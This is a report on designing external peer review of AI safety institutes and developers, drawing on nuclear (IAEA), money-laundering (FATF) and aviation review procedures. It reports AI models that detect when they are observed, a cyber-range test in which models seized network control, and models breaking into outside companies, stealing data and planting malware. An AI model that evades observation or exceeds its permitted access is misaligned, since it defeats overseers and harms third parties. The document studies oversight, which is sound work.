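# External peer review of AI safety regulators and developers: team design and independence from the host

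## What external review teams do and who reviews AI safety today

An external review team is a group of outside experts, often from several countries, who examine how an organisation (the host) handles safety and recommend changes. In artificial intelligence (AI), the host may be a public body that oversees the technology or a company that builds it. Outside review is much older than AI, and most of the evidence on how to design a team comes from nuclear safety, finance, human rights and environmental auditing.

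In nuclear regulation, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers review missions to member states that ask for them, according to the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR. The team includes IAEA staff and technical experts from other member states. It compares the country's laws and its regulator's working arrangements with the IAEA's safety standards. The IAEA acts as the secretariat, the standing body that recruits the team, runs the process and issues the report. Its safety standards are the reference standard, the written requirements against which the team judges the host.

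### Peer review, audit, inspection and model testing

People who write about AI use "review", "audit" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably, although the activities differ in purpose and in what they examine.

Peer review is examination by people who do the same kind of work elsewhere, mainly to help the host improve. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, does something similar in its country reviews of AI policy, which examine a government's AI strategy as a whole. It published reviews of Germany and Egypt in 2024. A peer review of an AI safety institute would cover narrower questions, such as how the institute chooses which models to test and what happens after a bad result, and it would need reviewers who run such tests themselves.

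An audit checks claims or conduct against stated criteria so that third parties such as customers, investors or legislators can rely on the result. In September 2026, six American technology companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check their safety controls.

Inspection rests on legal power. The host has to open its records or premises, and what the inspector finds may lead to a penalty. The US Federal Trade Commission, which has this kind of power, prepared for legal action against AI companies over product safety days after the accord, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News that draws on Bloomberg. The threat of penalties may also make companies less open. According to the same report, President Trump's AI task force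 had warned developers to report security incidents or face consequences. A month later, its officials were urging agencies to limit liability for such incidents for twelve months, arguing that the existing approach might discourage companies from sharing important information.

Model tests assess what an AI system can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one such test, whose results the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science ministry, announced on 1 December 2026. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company, and gave OpenAI's models a single goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and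 $168. AISI listed many caveats, including that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were on watch, and that a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than it had intended.

Those results provide a good deal of information about two models but very little about OpenAI. They don't show who in the company can stop a release, or how soon staff would notice an agent doing something nobody had asked for. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. Review teams examine a company's practices, including whether it keeps such safeguards working.

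Evaluators themselves doubt how much model tests can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models increasingly detect when they may be under observation, so evaluators are losing the ability to see how they behave unobserved. Mallen still thinks tests can be very meaningful, and cites fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue some distant goal. But if Selsam is right, the argument that a model is safe has to rely more on the developer's monitoring and internal controls, which also need to be checked.

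### Two kinds of host

A company's safety practice covers what its staff do while training a model, deciding on its release and supporting it after release. They measure dangerous capabilities, watch for unintended behaviour, protect the systems the model runs on and respond to incidents. A review team would want to know whether staff follow the written procedures under deadline, and whether a disagreement between safety and product staff has ever been decided in favour of the safety staff.

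A public body's practice consists of its legal powers, its independence, the competence of its staff, the soundness of its methods and its use of the results. Some of these are outside its control. For example, AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and only legislation could change that. A review team that considered this a weakness would have to address its recommendation to the government. The IAEA's regulatory missions handle the same problem by making recommendations to both the government and the regulator.

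Reviewers can also look for concrete evidence of whether an agency is independent. The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. Testing models would not reveal such a request, but reviewers might discover it by asking staff whom they answer to and then asking to see the correspondence.

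A body like AISI could find peers to review it, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. But Britain helped many of them get started, and several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software. Reviewers from those institutes would understand AISI's work quickly but might share its blind spots.

### Where a host can influence a review

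Host influence means any way the host changes what a review examines, finds or publishes, other than by supplying true information. The host can start to exert this influence before the team is formed.

A host that is free to refuse a review can bargain over its terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release. AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio cut back the scope of its work and in the end got four days, as it disclosed and NPR reported. The short schedule narrowed the review without OpenAI having to forbid any question. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public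 release.

Even a well-intentioned host would struggle to find a review team with no ties to it. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools in large firms, and the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with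 those they assess.

In many reviews, the host first assesses its own practice and sends this self-assessment to the team in advance with supporting documents, so the reviewers start from the host's account. Once they arrive, the host can still decide which staff they meet and which logs they read, unless the terms of the review give them free access. Omissions are hard to detect from the outside, which is one reason for using an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems.

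The host usually has the right to correct factual errors in the team's draft, but not to change the team's conclusions. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. Suppose the team writes that a company "rarely" rehearses shutting down a misbehaving model. The company may properly supply the dates of rehearsals the team missed, but if it asks the team to replace "rarely" with "periodically", it is trying to change a conclusion. It might also leave the conclusion alone and press the team to soften the recommendation based on it.

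The host can also influence what a review reveals by redacting confidential material before publication. Redaction is useful when a report describes security weaknesses, but a host can also use it to hide embarrassing findings. Evaluators of AI systems told NPR that no standards govern what their reports include or leave out. AI companies often mention outside evaluations in the "system card" that accompanies a new model, but give little detail on how the evaluators reached their results. Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites.

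In the last stage, the host responds to the review. It can accept a recommendation and then do nothing, and it faces little consequence if the report stayed private or nobody comes back to check.

### The position in late 2026

Governments scrutinize advanced AI mainly through model tests, which companies undergo voluntarily. In the United States, pre-release testing rests on the June 2026 executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The British institute depends on developers' goodwill. It plans to run the Zero Energy test on other companies' models, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). Members of the international network of such institutes have also held joint tests, in which several institutes evaluate the same model and compare methods. This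 adds a small element of peer review, since an institute whose results differ from the others' has reason to re-examine its own procedure.

When outside review depends on a developer's goodwill, the developer can choose who reviews its models, as Anthropic did in September 2026. It released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on the first of the month without giving AISI access beforehand, although American organisations had been able to test it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which follows a report in the Financial Times, describes this as the first time that AISI had no part in the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The British government did not dispute the report in its reply and pointed to AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. Anthropic gave no reason. Some British officials suspected a request from Washington,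 but nobody had confirmed one at the time, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which also retells the Financial Times story. Anthropic did promise "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had completed their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Access returned after 17 days. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but he also told Bloomberg that a country reliant on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome",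 in an interview published in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A host's home government can therefore block a review, as can the host itself, and a rule that bound only the company would not prevent the government from doing so.

The White House Accord comes closer to a review of practice. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to maintain four layers of control: technical and operational safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside auditor or evaluator is to assess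 whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

The company itself decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls operate as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common, government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies are to work out standards among themselves. The clauses that The Western Journal quotes send the auditor's report to the board committee and contain no promise to publish it. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that broke it would face embarrassment at most.

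At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safeguards. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

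Some people support peer review by invitation, the model that nuclear regulators use, because they think a host that asks for reviewers will show them its real problems and act on their advice. Others argue that the hosts that most need review are the least likely to ask for it, so they want audit laws that hosts cannot refuse. A third group cares most about who controls the findings. They want outside assessors, some embedded in the developer, who reach their own conclusions and can publish them without the host's consent.

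## The case for peer review by invitation

Supporters of review by invitation point out that the host's own staff have most of the information a review team needs, and that a team visiting for two weeks won't find much of it without their help. The team depends on officials to mention that inspections follow habit rather than a written plan, or that a post has been empty for a year because the pay is too low. Few people would say this to a visitor who can fine their employer, but they are more likely to say it to one whom their own director invited. American officials used similar reasoning when they urged limits on liability for AI security incidents. The director may even want the problem in the report, since a recommendation from foreign experts can help in an argument with the finance ministry.

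Invitation also suits the legal position of public bodies, since each state is responsible for nuclear safety on its own territory. Even if the IAEA could insist on a review, the host would still issue the visas, translate the documents and bring staff to the interviews, and an unwilling host could delay all of this.

Reviewers learn from the visit too. An inspector who spends two weeks watching another country's regulator may go home with a better way to rank sites by risk, or realise that her own agency shares a weakness she saw in the host. The IAEA counts such learning among the aims of its reviews and keeps a database of good practices that teams have found. The chance to learn may also help explain why national regulators lend senior staff for weeks at a time.

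Hosts seem to act on much of the advice. According to the IAEA's *IRRS home*, a web page on its review service for regulators, follow-up teams checked 669 earlier recommendations and suggestions between 2018 and 2022 and found that hosts had dealt with just under 85 percent. Rates for individual states ranged from 50 to 98 percent. But governments had requested these visits, so the figures leave out any state that ignored its report and never invited the team back.

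### From the request to the first impressions

The IAEA created the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) in 2006 to replace several overlapping review services, and it had completed 149 missions by the end of 2024. Japan hosted a team from 26 January to 6 February 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Lithuania hosted one in May, according to *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026), a notice from VATESI, the Lithuanian nuclear regulator.

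The rules are in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), which replaced the 2013 edition. The 2018 edition appears to be current, since the section numbers cited on the web page still match it.

A government usually applies two to three years before the visit. The IAEA may suggest a review to a state it thinks would benefit, but the state decides whether to have one. The agency then appoints a coordinator from its own staff, and the host's regulator names a senior employee as liaison officer, the team's main contact. Ideally, a state hosts a full mission every ten years, with a follow-up visit two to four years after each one.

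The team leader and the coordinator meet the host six to nine months before the mission, typically for two days at the regulator's headquarters. They agree on terms of reference, which the coordinator and a host representative, usually the liaison officer, endorse. The terms set the dates and scope of the mission and cover the make-up of the team, the delivery date for the advance material, the organisations reviewers will visit, plans for a press conference and the confidentiality of the report.

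The host has some say over the scope, but some omissions mean the mission no longer counts as a full review. A full mission covers ten modules: the government's duties, the country's part in international safety arrangements, the regulator's responsibilities, its management system, and its work in licensing, safety assessment, inspection, enforcement, rule-making and emergency preparedness. A government that wants to leave out an agency or a type of facility has to notify the IAEA formally, which then offers a "limited scope" mission. A mission that leaves out only a few low-risk activities still counts as full. The host and the IAEA also choose some policy issues for senior people to discuss, such as the regulator's independence or a shortage of staff. The host is responsible for identifying these issues, and the IAEA can propose others.

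Meanwhile the host reviews itself, which may take nine months or longer. The IAEA supplies free software with questions for each module, drawn from its safety standards. The questions cover whether a rule exists and whether staff use it. Officials answer them, attach supporting documents, analyse the results for weaknesses and write an initial action plan with deadlines and the names of the people or institutions responsible. Every agency that does part of the regulatory work takes part. The IAEA regards the mission that follows as a check by peers on this self-assessment, so a careless self-assessment undermines the whole review.

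The action plan gives the host a reason to be candid. If the team recommends something already in the host's plan, it acknowledges this in the report and the executive summary. The IAEA also says that the number of recommendations does not measure how regulators perform against each other. A host that admits to ten weaknesses therefore loses less than it would under a scoring system, and it gets public credit for finding them if the report is published.

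The host must send the advance material, including the self-assessment and the action plan, at least two months before the mission. It may also include the main safety laws, an organisation chart with a list of staff and their functions, inspection procedures, and the previous year's inspections and enforcement actions. The IAEA also lists copies of informal working arrangements between the regulator and other national bodies. The host translates the essential documents into English. If the material arrives late or is too poor to review, the coordinator can postpone the mission after consulting the team leader, although the IAEA treats this as a last resort.

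Each reviewer then reads the material for their modules and compares it with the safety standards. At least two weeks before the mission, while there is still time to change the programme, the reviewers send the leader and the coordinator a short written account of their first impressions. They also prepare questions, and the IAEA encourages them to start drafting their parts of the report. Just before the mission begins, the leader summarises the first impressions for the reviewers and the host.

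### Two weeks on site

A mission lasts 9 to 15 days. In the IAEA's model timetable, the team meets on Sunday to go over the method and share first impressions. On Monday it holds an entrance meeting with government officials and the regulator's senior managers, where the team leader emphasises that the mission is "not an inspection or audit".

Staff learn from the statement that the visit will not lead to a penalty or to a verdict that outsiders are meant to rely on. The host's authorities alone decide whether to carry out the recommendations. Because of the statement, reviewers also have to accept ways of regulating that differ from their own, provided these are compatible with the IAEA's standards.

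Over the following days the reviewers read further documents, watch the regulator's staff at work, and interview people at the regulator, other government departments, research institutes and regulated organisations. The IAEA wants the interviews to be an exchange of views and not an interrogation, but it expects reviewers to start with a general question and keep asking others until there is enough evidence to support the original answer. Reviewers use the self-assessment as a guide and verify its contents, but may depart from its structure when an issue is difficult or contentious.

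Reviewers can learn things by observation that they can't learn from documents. They may sit in on a management meeting, a training session or a meeting between the regulator and a company it licenses. They learn how staff apply the written procedures, how committed people are, and whether anyone could later trace how the regulator reached a decision. The IAEA warns reviewers not to draw conclusions from an activity unless they understand its context.

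Reviewers visit sites such as power plants and hospitals to watch the regulator's inspectors at work. They tell staff that the facility itself is not under review, and they interview its senior manager about relations with the regulator. The IAEA prefers the regulator to stay out of the room when reviewers talk to a licensed company, so that the conversation can be frank. The visits take place in the first four days, which leaves time to use the results in the report.

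The whole team meets at the end of each day, typically for an hour. Reviewers describe what they have seen, point out gaps and contradictions, and tell colleagues about anything relevant to another module. From the middle of the first week, they go through the wording of possible recommendations in detail.

The team makes two kinds of proposals, recommendations and suggestions, based on the IAEA's hierarchy of standards. The IAEA's Safety Requirements set out what a state must do, and its Safety Guides contain advice on how to do it. The team makes a recommendation when the host does not fully meet a requirement because an arrangement is missing, incomplete or badly carried out. It makes a suggestion when the host meets the requirement but could do better. For example, if a requirement calls for an inspection plan and a regulator has none, the team would recommend that the regulator "should"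 make one. If the regulator had an adequate plan but spent as much time on minor sites as on dangerous ones, the team might suggest that it "should consider" ranking them. Reviewers must recommend a remedy for every failure to meet a requirement that they identify, and may not omit one out of politeness.

A good practice is something the host does better than regulators elsewhere generally do, and well enough for others to copy. For each conclusion, the report gives the fact the team observed and the passage in the standards that supports its judgment, so readers can check whether a recommendation follows from the evidence or reflects a reviewer's preference for how things are done at home.

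Each day, reviewers write their parts of the preliminary report, and colleagues who did not take part in the relevant interviews check them for errors and contradictions. In the model timetable, the host receives the draft on the second Tuesday, comments on it by Wednesday and hears the main findings at an exit meeting on Friday. The host may correct facts, but the team decides the conclusions.

### Who sits on the team

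According to the IAEA, a team typically has 12 to 21 experts, including the agency's own staff. A country without nuclear power plants gets about 12, one with fewer than five reactors gets about 16, and one with more gets about 21. The team leader and the deputy are senior regulators from member states. The leader usually has no module to review and so has time to supervise the others.

The IAEA selects the team in consultation with the host and tries to avoid conflicts of interest. Nobody from the host country may be a member. Observers from other states may accompany the team if the host agrees. Ideally, at least half of the reviewers have been through an IRRS mission before, as reviewers or as host staff, and each working group has at least one of them. The rest learn on the job, preferably after an IAEA course. Finding enough leaders and experts is hard every year. According to its web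 page, the agency had trained 120 people in three courses.

All team members work in English, and the IAEA would like as many as possible to also speak a language of the host country. A single working language lets people from a dozen countries write one report in two weeks, but it excludes good regulators who write English badly.

### The mission to China

In July 2025 an IRRS team finished a 12-day mission to China at the request of the Chinese government. The team consisted of 20 senior regulators from 17 states, including Russia and the United States, and four IAEA staff (IAEA, 2025). Japan sent an observer. Mark Foy, a former head of the British nuclear regulator, ONR, led the team. The Russian regulator, Rostechnadzor, sent the head of its special security department, and a specialist from a Russian nuclear safety centre also took part. Rostechnadzor (2025) described the regulators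 of Pakistan and the United Kingdom as chairing the mission.

The Chinese regulator had much more to oversee than at the previous IRRS visit in 2016. The number of reactors in operation had risen from 32 to 59, and another 32 were under construction. Reviewers interviewed the regulator's staff and leaders and met senior people from the authorities for atomic energy, health and energy. They also watched the regulator's oversight at seven kinds of site, including a power plant, a waste facility and a hospital.

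The team praised the regulator's use of AI tools in its decisions and safety oversight. It proposed a documented process for planning inspections of nuclear facilities, a comprehensive programme for overseeing safety culture, clearer strategies for protecting people in an emergency, and better procedures for keeping Chinese rules in line with the latest IAEA standards. The team also stressed that the regulator's staff had to grow with the industry. World Nuclear News put this point in its headline, *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*, while the IAEA's own announcement opened with China's "significant progress".

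The mission is good evidence that cooperative review can work despite political disagreements. Officials from governments that disagreed on much else examined China's regulator together and agreed on what it should improve. It is hard to imagine China admitting the same people as inspectors with the power to punish.

The IAEA mission to China is weaker evidence that an invited team hears about the host's real problems. The shortage of staff was one of the mission's two policy issues, along with the effect of AI on regulation. Since hosts are responsible for identifying such issues, Chinese officials may have raised the shortage themselves, as supporters of invitation would predict. But the IAEA can propose issues too, and anyone who compared the number of reactors with the number of inspectors could have guessed this one. Stronger evidence would be a weakness that staff volunteered and outsiders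 could not have guessed. The Chinese government said it planned to publish the full report, which is more likely than a press release to include such details.

### Where the host is present

The host takes part in almost every step of an IRRS review. It chooses when to request one, and two or three years' notice gives it time to prepare. The regulator may benefit from writing its missing procedures before the team arrives, but the team then sees it at its best. The IAEA coordinator recruits the leader and the deputy "in conjunction with the host country". At the preparatory meeting, the host agrees on the expertise the team needs and can make specific requests for reviewers. It also agrees on the scope, and its liaison officer supplies the detailed list of organisations to interview and visit.

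The host writes the self-assessment on which the reviewers base their questions. Many reviewers cannot read the original documents, so they rely on the host's translations and interpreters. They can verify an answer they are given much more easily than they can notice that a document was never translated.

The host receives the team's summary of first impressions just before the mission. This can save everybody time, because staff can look for documents that will clear up a misunderstanding. Managers can also see from the summary what the team is suspicious about and agree on an answer before the interviews start.

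The IAEA expects the liaison officer to attend the daily team meetings during the mission. The officer can correct a mistake the same evening and arrange another interview for the next morning. But a reviewer may be slower to tell the team that a senior manager seems incompetent when one of that manager's colleagues is in the room. People who spoke in confidence have more to lose. A plant manager might complain about the regulator in an interview that the regulator had chosen not to attend. The reviewers are then supposed to discuss the visit at the team meeting, where the liaison officer can hear what the manager said and easily work out who said it. The host also has to provide a reasonably private room where reviewers can discuss such matters instead, but they have to remember to use it.

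Reviewers also show their draft recommendations to the host's staff as early as they can to get reactions. By the time the host formally comments on the report, it has had many chances to argue.

Some of these steps, such as agreeing the scope, are host influence in the strict sense because they openly change what the team examines. Others only give the host an opportunity to influence the review, and whether it does so depends on the people involved. The IAEA also limits the host's influence. It makes the final selection of team members, excludes the host's nationals, withholds the full-scope label from a mission with large gaps, and can refuse to start if the material is poor. Reviewers must check the self-assessment and may go beyond it. These rules protect better against a host that wants to narrow the review than against one that coaches its staff.

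Supporters of invitation could reply that a host will be candid only if it is present, and that officials who help to shape a recommendation are more likely to carry it out. This is a fair defence of showing the host early drafts and giving it a say in the scope. It is less convincing as a reason to give the host a say in the choice of leader or to have the liaison officer at every meeting, because staff could be just as open with a leader whom the IAEA had picked alone. The hardest test of the defence is whether invited teams catch serious failures, a question critics raise about the mission that visited Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident.

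### What an AI regulator could copy

A body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could copy most of the preparation. It could sign terms of reference listing the staff, records and tests open to reviewers. It could also answer questions about its own work and send the answers two months before the review. The questions might cover how it chooses models, how often developers have cut short its time with a model, and what it did after its last alarming result. The IAEA's request that hosts describe informal working arrangements would be particularly useful. At CAISI, the American testing body, that description would cover the request for informal reports to a White House office.

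Reviewers could also watch a model test from set-up to final report. At the Zero Energy test, for example, an observer could have found out whether anyone was supposed to check the misconfigured router, and whether the same gap might affect other tests.

In an AI review, the equivalent of a site visit would be a trip to a developer. Reviewers would watch the institute's staff deal with the company. After explaining that they had not come to review the company's models, they would speak to its engineers alone. The engineers may know whether the institute asks hard questions or avoids them for fear of losing access. An AI review could also improve on the nuclear procedure with simple changes. The liaison officer could attend only the first half of each daily meeting, to deal with facts and the timetable. The organiser could choose the team leader without the host's involvement and pick some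 of the interviewees at random from the staff list.

AI does not yet have an agreed standard like the IAEA's, so reviewers could not separate recommendations from suggestions in the same way. It also lacks a secretariat like the IAEA's, with permanent staff who receive requests, train reviewers and keep the templates. The international network of AI institutes might take on this work, but it would need some employees who do not belong to any of the institutes under review.

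Reviewers would be scarce. Only ten other countries have a counterpart to the British institute, so even a team of 12 would need more than one person from some of them. Nobody has reviewed an AI institute in this way before, so the first teams could not meet the IAEA's target that half the members have review experience. They could include a few veterans of nuclear missions, who know how to run an interview and write a report in two weeks, alongside people who test models.

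The legal powers differ as well. Much of an IRRS mission covers licensing, inspection and enforcement, and reviewers would have little to examine in those areas at an institute that relies on companies' goodwill.

The IAEA's timetable is too slow for reviewing how an AI institute tests models. By the end of a nine-month self-assessment, developers might have replaced the models whose testing the institute describes. The institute's legal basis, funding and independence change less often, so reviewers could examine these in full every few years and make a much shorter visit each year to review testing methods. For the annual visit, the institute would update its previous answers instead of writing new ones.

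The procedure is harder to apply to an AI company. IRRS teams review regulators, and the IAEA has a separate service for the safety of operating power plants. But one IRRS mission resembles a review of a safety department inside a company. The IAEA uses radiation in its own laboratories, where an internal regulator made up of IAEA staff oversees safety. At the request of the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, ten experts from ten countries reviewed this regulator. It was the first time an IRRS team had examined an organisation that does not belong to a single state. The IAEA reported that the team called for a review of whether the regulator had enough people and money, and asked the agency to consider formal arrangements to keep the regulator independent.

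A safety department at an AI developer could have the same weaknesses, since its budget and authority come from the managers whose projects it may need to stop. Outside peers would know what to ask about that. But the reviewers of the IAEA's regulator did not work for its competitors, whereas the people who best understand a safety department at OpenAI work at companies such as Anthropic and Google. OpenAI would have good commercial reasons to keep them away from its unreleased models. The IAEA team also included two staff from the agency itself, which was the host. An AI company that copied this would have its own employees helping to judge it.

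## The case for review that the host cannot refuse

Voluntary reviews cover only the hosts that ask for them. A regulator that overlooks violations by a powerful company has good reasons not to ask, and so does a developer that has cut safety tests to meet a launch date. Supporters of mandatory review therefore find little reassurance in the record of voluntary nuclear reviews, since the worst hosts may never have taken part. In AI, no law required Anthropic to give the British testers access to Claude Mythos 5.1, so it could release the model without doing so.

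Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, apply the argument to AI companies. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that backs a federal bill on outside verification, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. They note that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies, stealing data from one and planting malware in another. Anthropic found out months later, when it searched its records after OpenAI had announced a similar incident. They argue that no independent institution would have discovered the break-ins if Anthropic had kept quiet. The argument is less convincing for OpenAI's incident, because Hugging Face, the company its models attacked, noticed the intrusion itself. An outside auditor without the right to search Anthropic's logs might also have missed the break-ins, as Anthropic's own staff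 had.

Mandatory review also puts candid companies at less of a disadvantage. When reviews are voluntary, a company that invites reviewers faces delay and bad publicity that its competitors can avoid by refusing. If every large developer has to go through the same review, a bad finding is still embarrassing, but customers can compare it with the findings about other companies.

A host can ignore the advice it asked for, so supporters of mandatory review also want someone else to set a deadline for following it and to act if the host misses that deadline. The most developed system of this kind deals with money laundering.

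### How the Financial Action Task Force reviews its members

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body of about 40 members that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Its members undergo peer reviews called mutual evaluations and adopt each report together. Regional bodies, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess other countries and should follow the same core elements, according to FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023).

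The current round of evaluations began in 2024 and follows a six-year cycle. The steps below come from the October 2024 text of the procedures (FATF, 2024), but the procedures' web page dates the latest amendment to June 2026 (FATF, 2022).

The members decide the order of the evaluations. They mainly consider how long ago each country was last evaluated, but also its risks and the size of its economy and financial sector. A country can volunteer to go earlier, but any change to the schedule needs the members' approval.

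FATF's president confirms the team at least seven months before the visit. It usually has five or six assessors and includes at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. Member governments volunteer the assessors, who must have passed a training course. The host learns who they are but has no say in the choice, except that the secretariat needs its consent to add someone from a regional body, the IMF or the World Bank. Every member also has to supply a minimum number of experts over the round. Those that fall short by June 2031 will pay a charge, and a country can lose its membership for a serious or continuous failure. The IAEA struggles every year to find enough reviewers and has no comparable way to make its member states supply them.

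The host sends information about its laws and risks seven months ahead. The team then writes a note on which areas deserve more or less attention. It tries to agree on these with the host but makes the final decision. Meanwhile, other governments report how well the host has cooperated with them, for example when they asked for help with an investigation. These reports give the team evidence that the host did not select, though the host can respond to them.

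The team rates law and results separately. "Technical compliance" means that the country has the laws, rules and institutions that FATF's 40 recommendations call for. Each recommendation gets one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant. In the current round, the team mainly re-examines recommendations where the country's arrangements or FATF's standards have changed. "Effectiveness" means that the system works in practice. The team grades it as high, substantial, moderate or low for each of 11 outcomes, one of which is that the authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering. A country with an excellent law and no prosecutions could therefore do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness. The burden is on the country to show that its system is effective.

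A similar distinction would be useful in AI. If reviewers gave a developer a single grade, a good written policy could hide poor practice.

The visit typically takes 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings. Assessors can meet banks and other private organisations without officials present if they think officials would inhibit the conversation. On the last day, they give the host a written summary of their preliminary findings.

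At least 29 weeks pass between the visit and the members' discussion. The team sends the host a first draft with ratings, and the host has four weeks to comment. A revised draft then goes to the host and to outside reviewers, generally three, who come from different countries than the assessors. The reviewers check whether the evidence supports the ratings and whether the report is consistent with FATF's earlier decisions. They can't change the report, but the team has to answer all their substantive comments, which the host also sees.

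If the host still disputes a rating, it meets the team to argue its case at least nine weeks before the plenary, the meeting of all members. A co-chair of FATF's working group on evaluations usually attends. The team then decides whether to change the draft, which every member receives six weeks before the plenary. The co-chairs select the most important disagreements, usually five and never more than seven. The working group tries to settle these, and the plenary discusses what remains.

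The FATF plenary typically spends three to four hours on a report before adopting it. It can order changes only by consensus, so a host that wants a better rating has to persuade the whole membership. The adopted report belongs to FATF and not just to the assessors. FATF publishes it after a further check for quality and consistency.

Each report lists key recommended actions, normally no more than two or three for each outcome. FATF's president sends the list to the responsible minister, and the country generally has three years to act. A country with good ratings then reports on its own progress. If a country's system needs major improvements, outside experts analyse its report. FATF can refer the weakest countries to its International Co-operation Review Group, which monitors them more directly. A country that has not dealt with its deficiencies after a year of observation can end up on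 the "grey list", a public list of countries under closer monitoring, according to AML Intelligence (2022), a trade publication. Foreign banks may then ask more questions about payments to and from that country, which gives its businesses a reason to press the government for reform.

A host can't end a FATF evaluation by no longer cooperating. If it misses deadlines, FATF's president can write to the minister and FATF can publicise the delay. When postponing the evaluation isn't practical, the team finishes the report with the information it has. The country has to demonstrate that it meets the standards, so it gains little by withholding documents.

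### Aviation and nuclear safety

In 1996 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, began to assess how states supervised their airlines, at the states' request. In 1998 its assembly decided to make the reviews regular and mandatory for all members, and the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme started in January 1999.

ICAO chooses the auditors, who examine a country's aviation authorities using a standard set of questions on matters such as pilot licensing, airline certification and accident investigation. ICAO publishes a score calculated from the answers, and the state writes a plan to correct the weaknesses. Since 2013 ICAO has monitored states continuously and used risk to help decide where to send auditors, instead of visiting every state on a fixed cycle.

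If the auditors find an immediate danger that the host state is not controlling, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". It informs the other member states and makes the concern public if the host doesn't resolve it in time. ICAO can't ground an airline, but other governments can refuse to let its planes land. FATF similarly relies on banks and governments to respond to its list. An international AI secretariat would probably also have to leave penalties to others.

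The European Union's Nuclear Safety Directive, adopted in 2009 and strengthened in 2014, requires each member state to assess its own nuclear safety framework and regulator at least every ten years, invite an international peer review, and report the outcome to the European Commission and the other members. The state can use the IAEA's review service, so the procedure stays cooperative and the state keeps some control over the date. If it never sent an invitation, the Commission could take it to court. But the directive doesn't oblige a state to accept the reviewers' recommendations.

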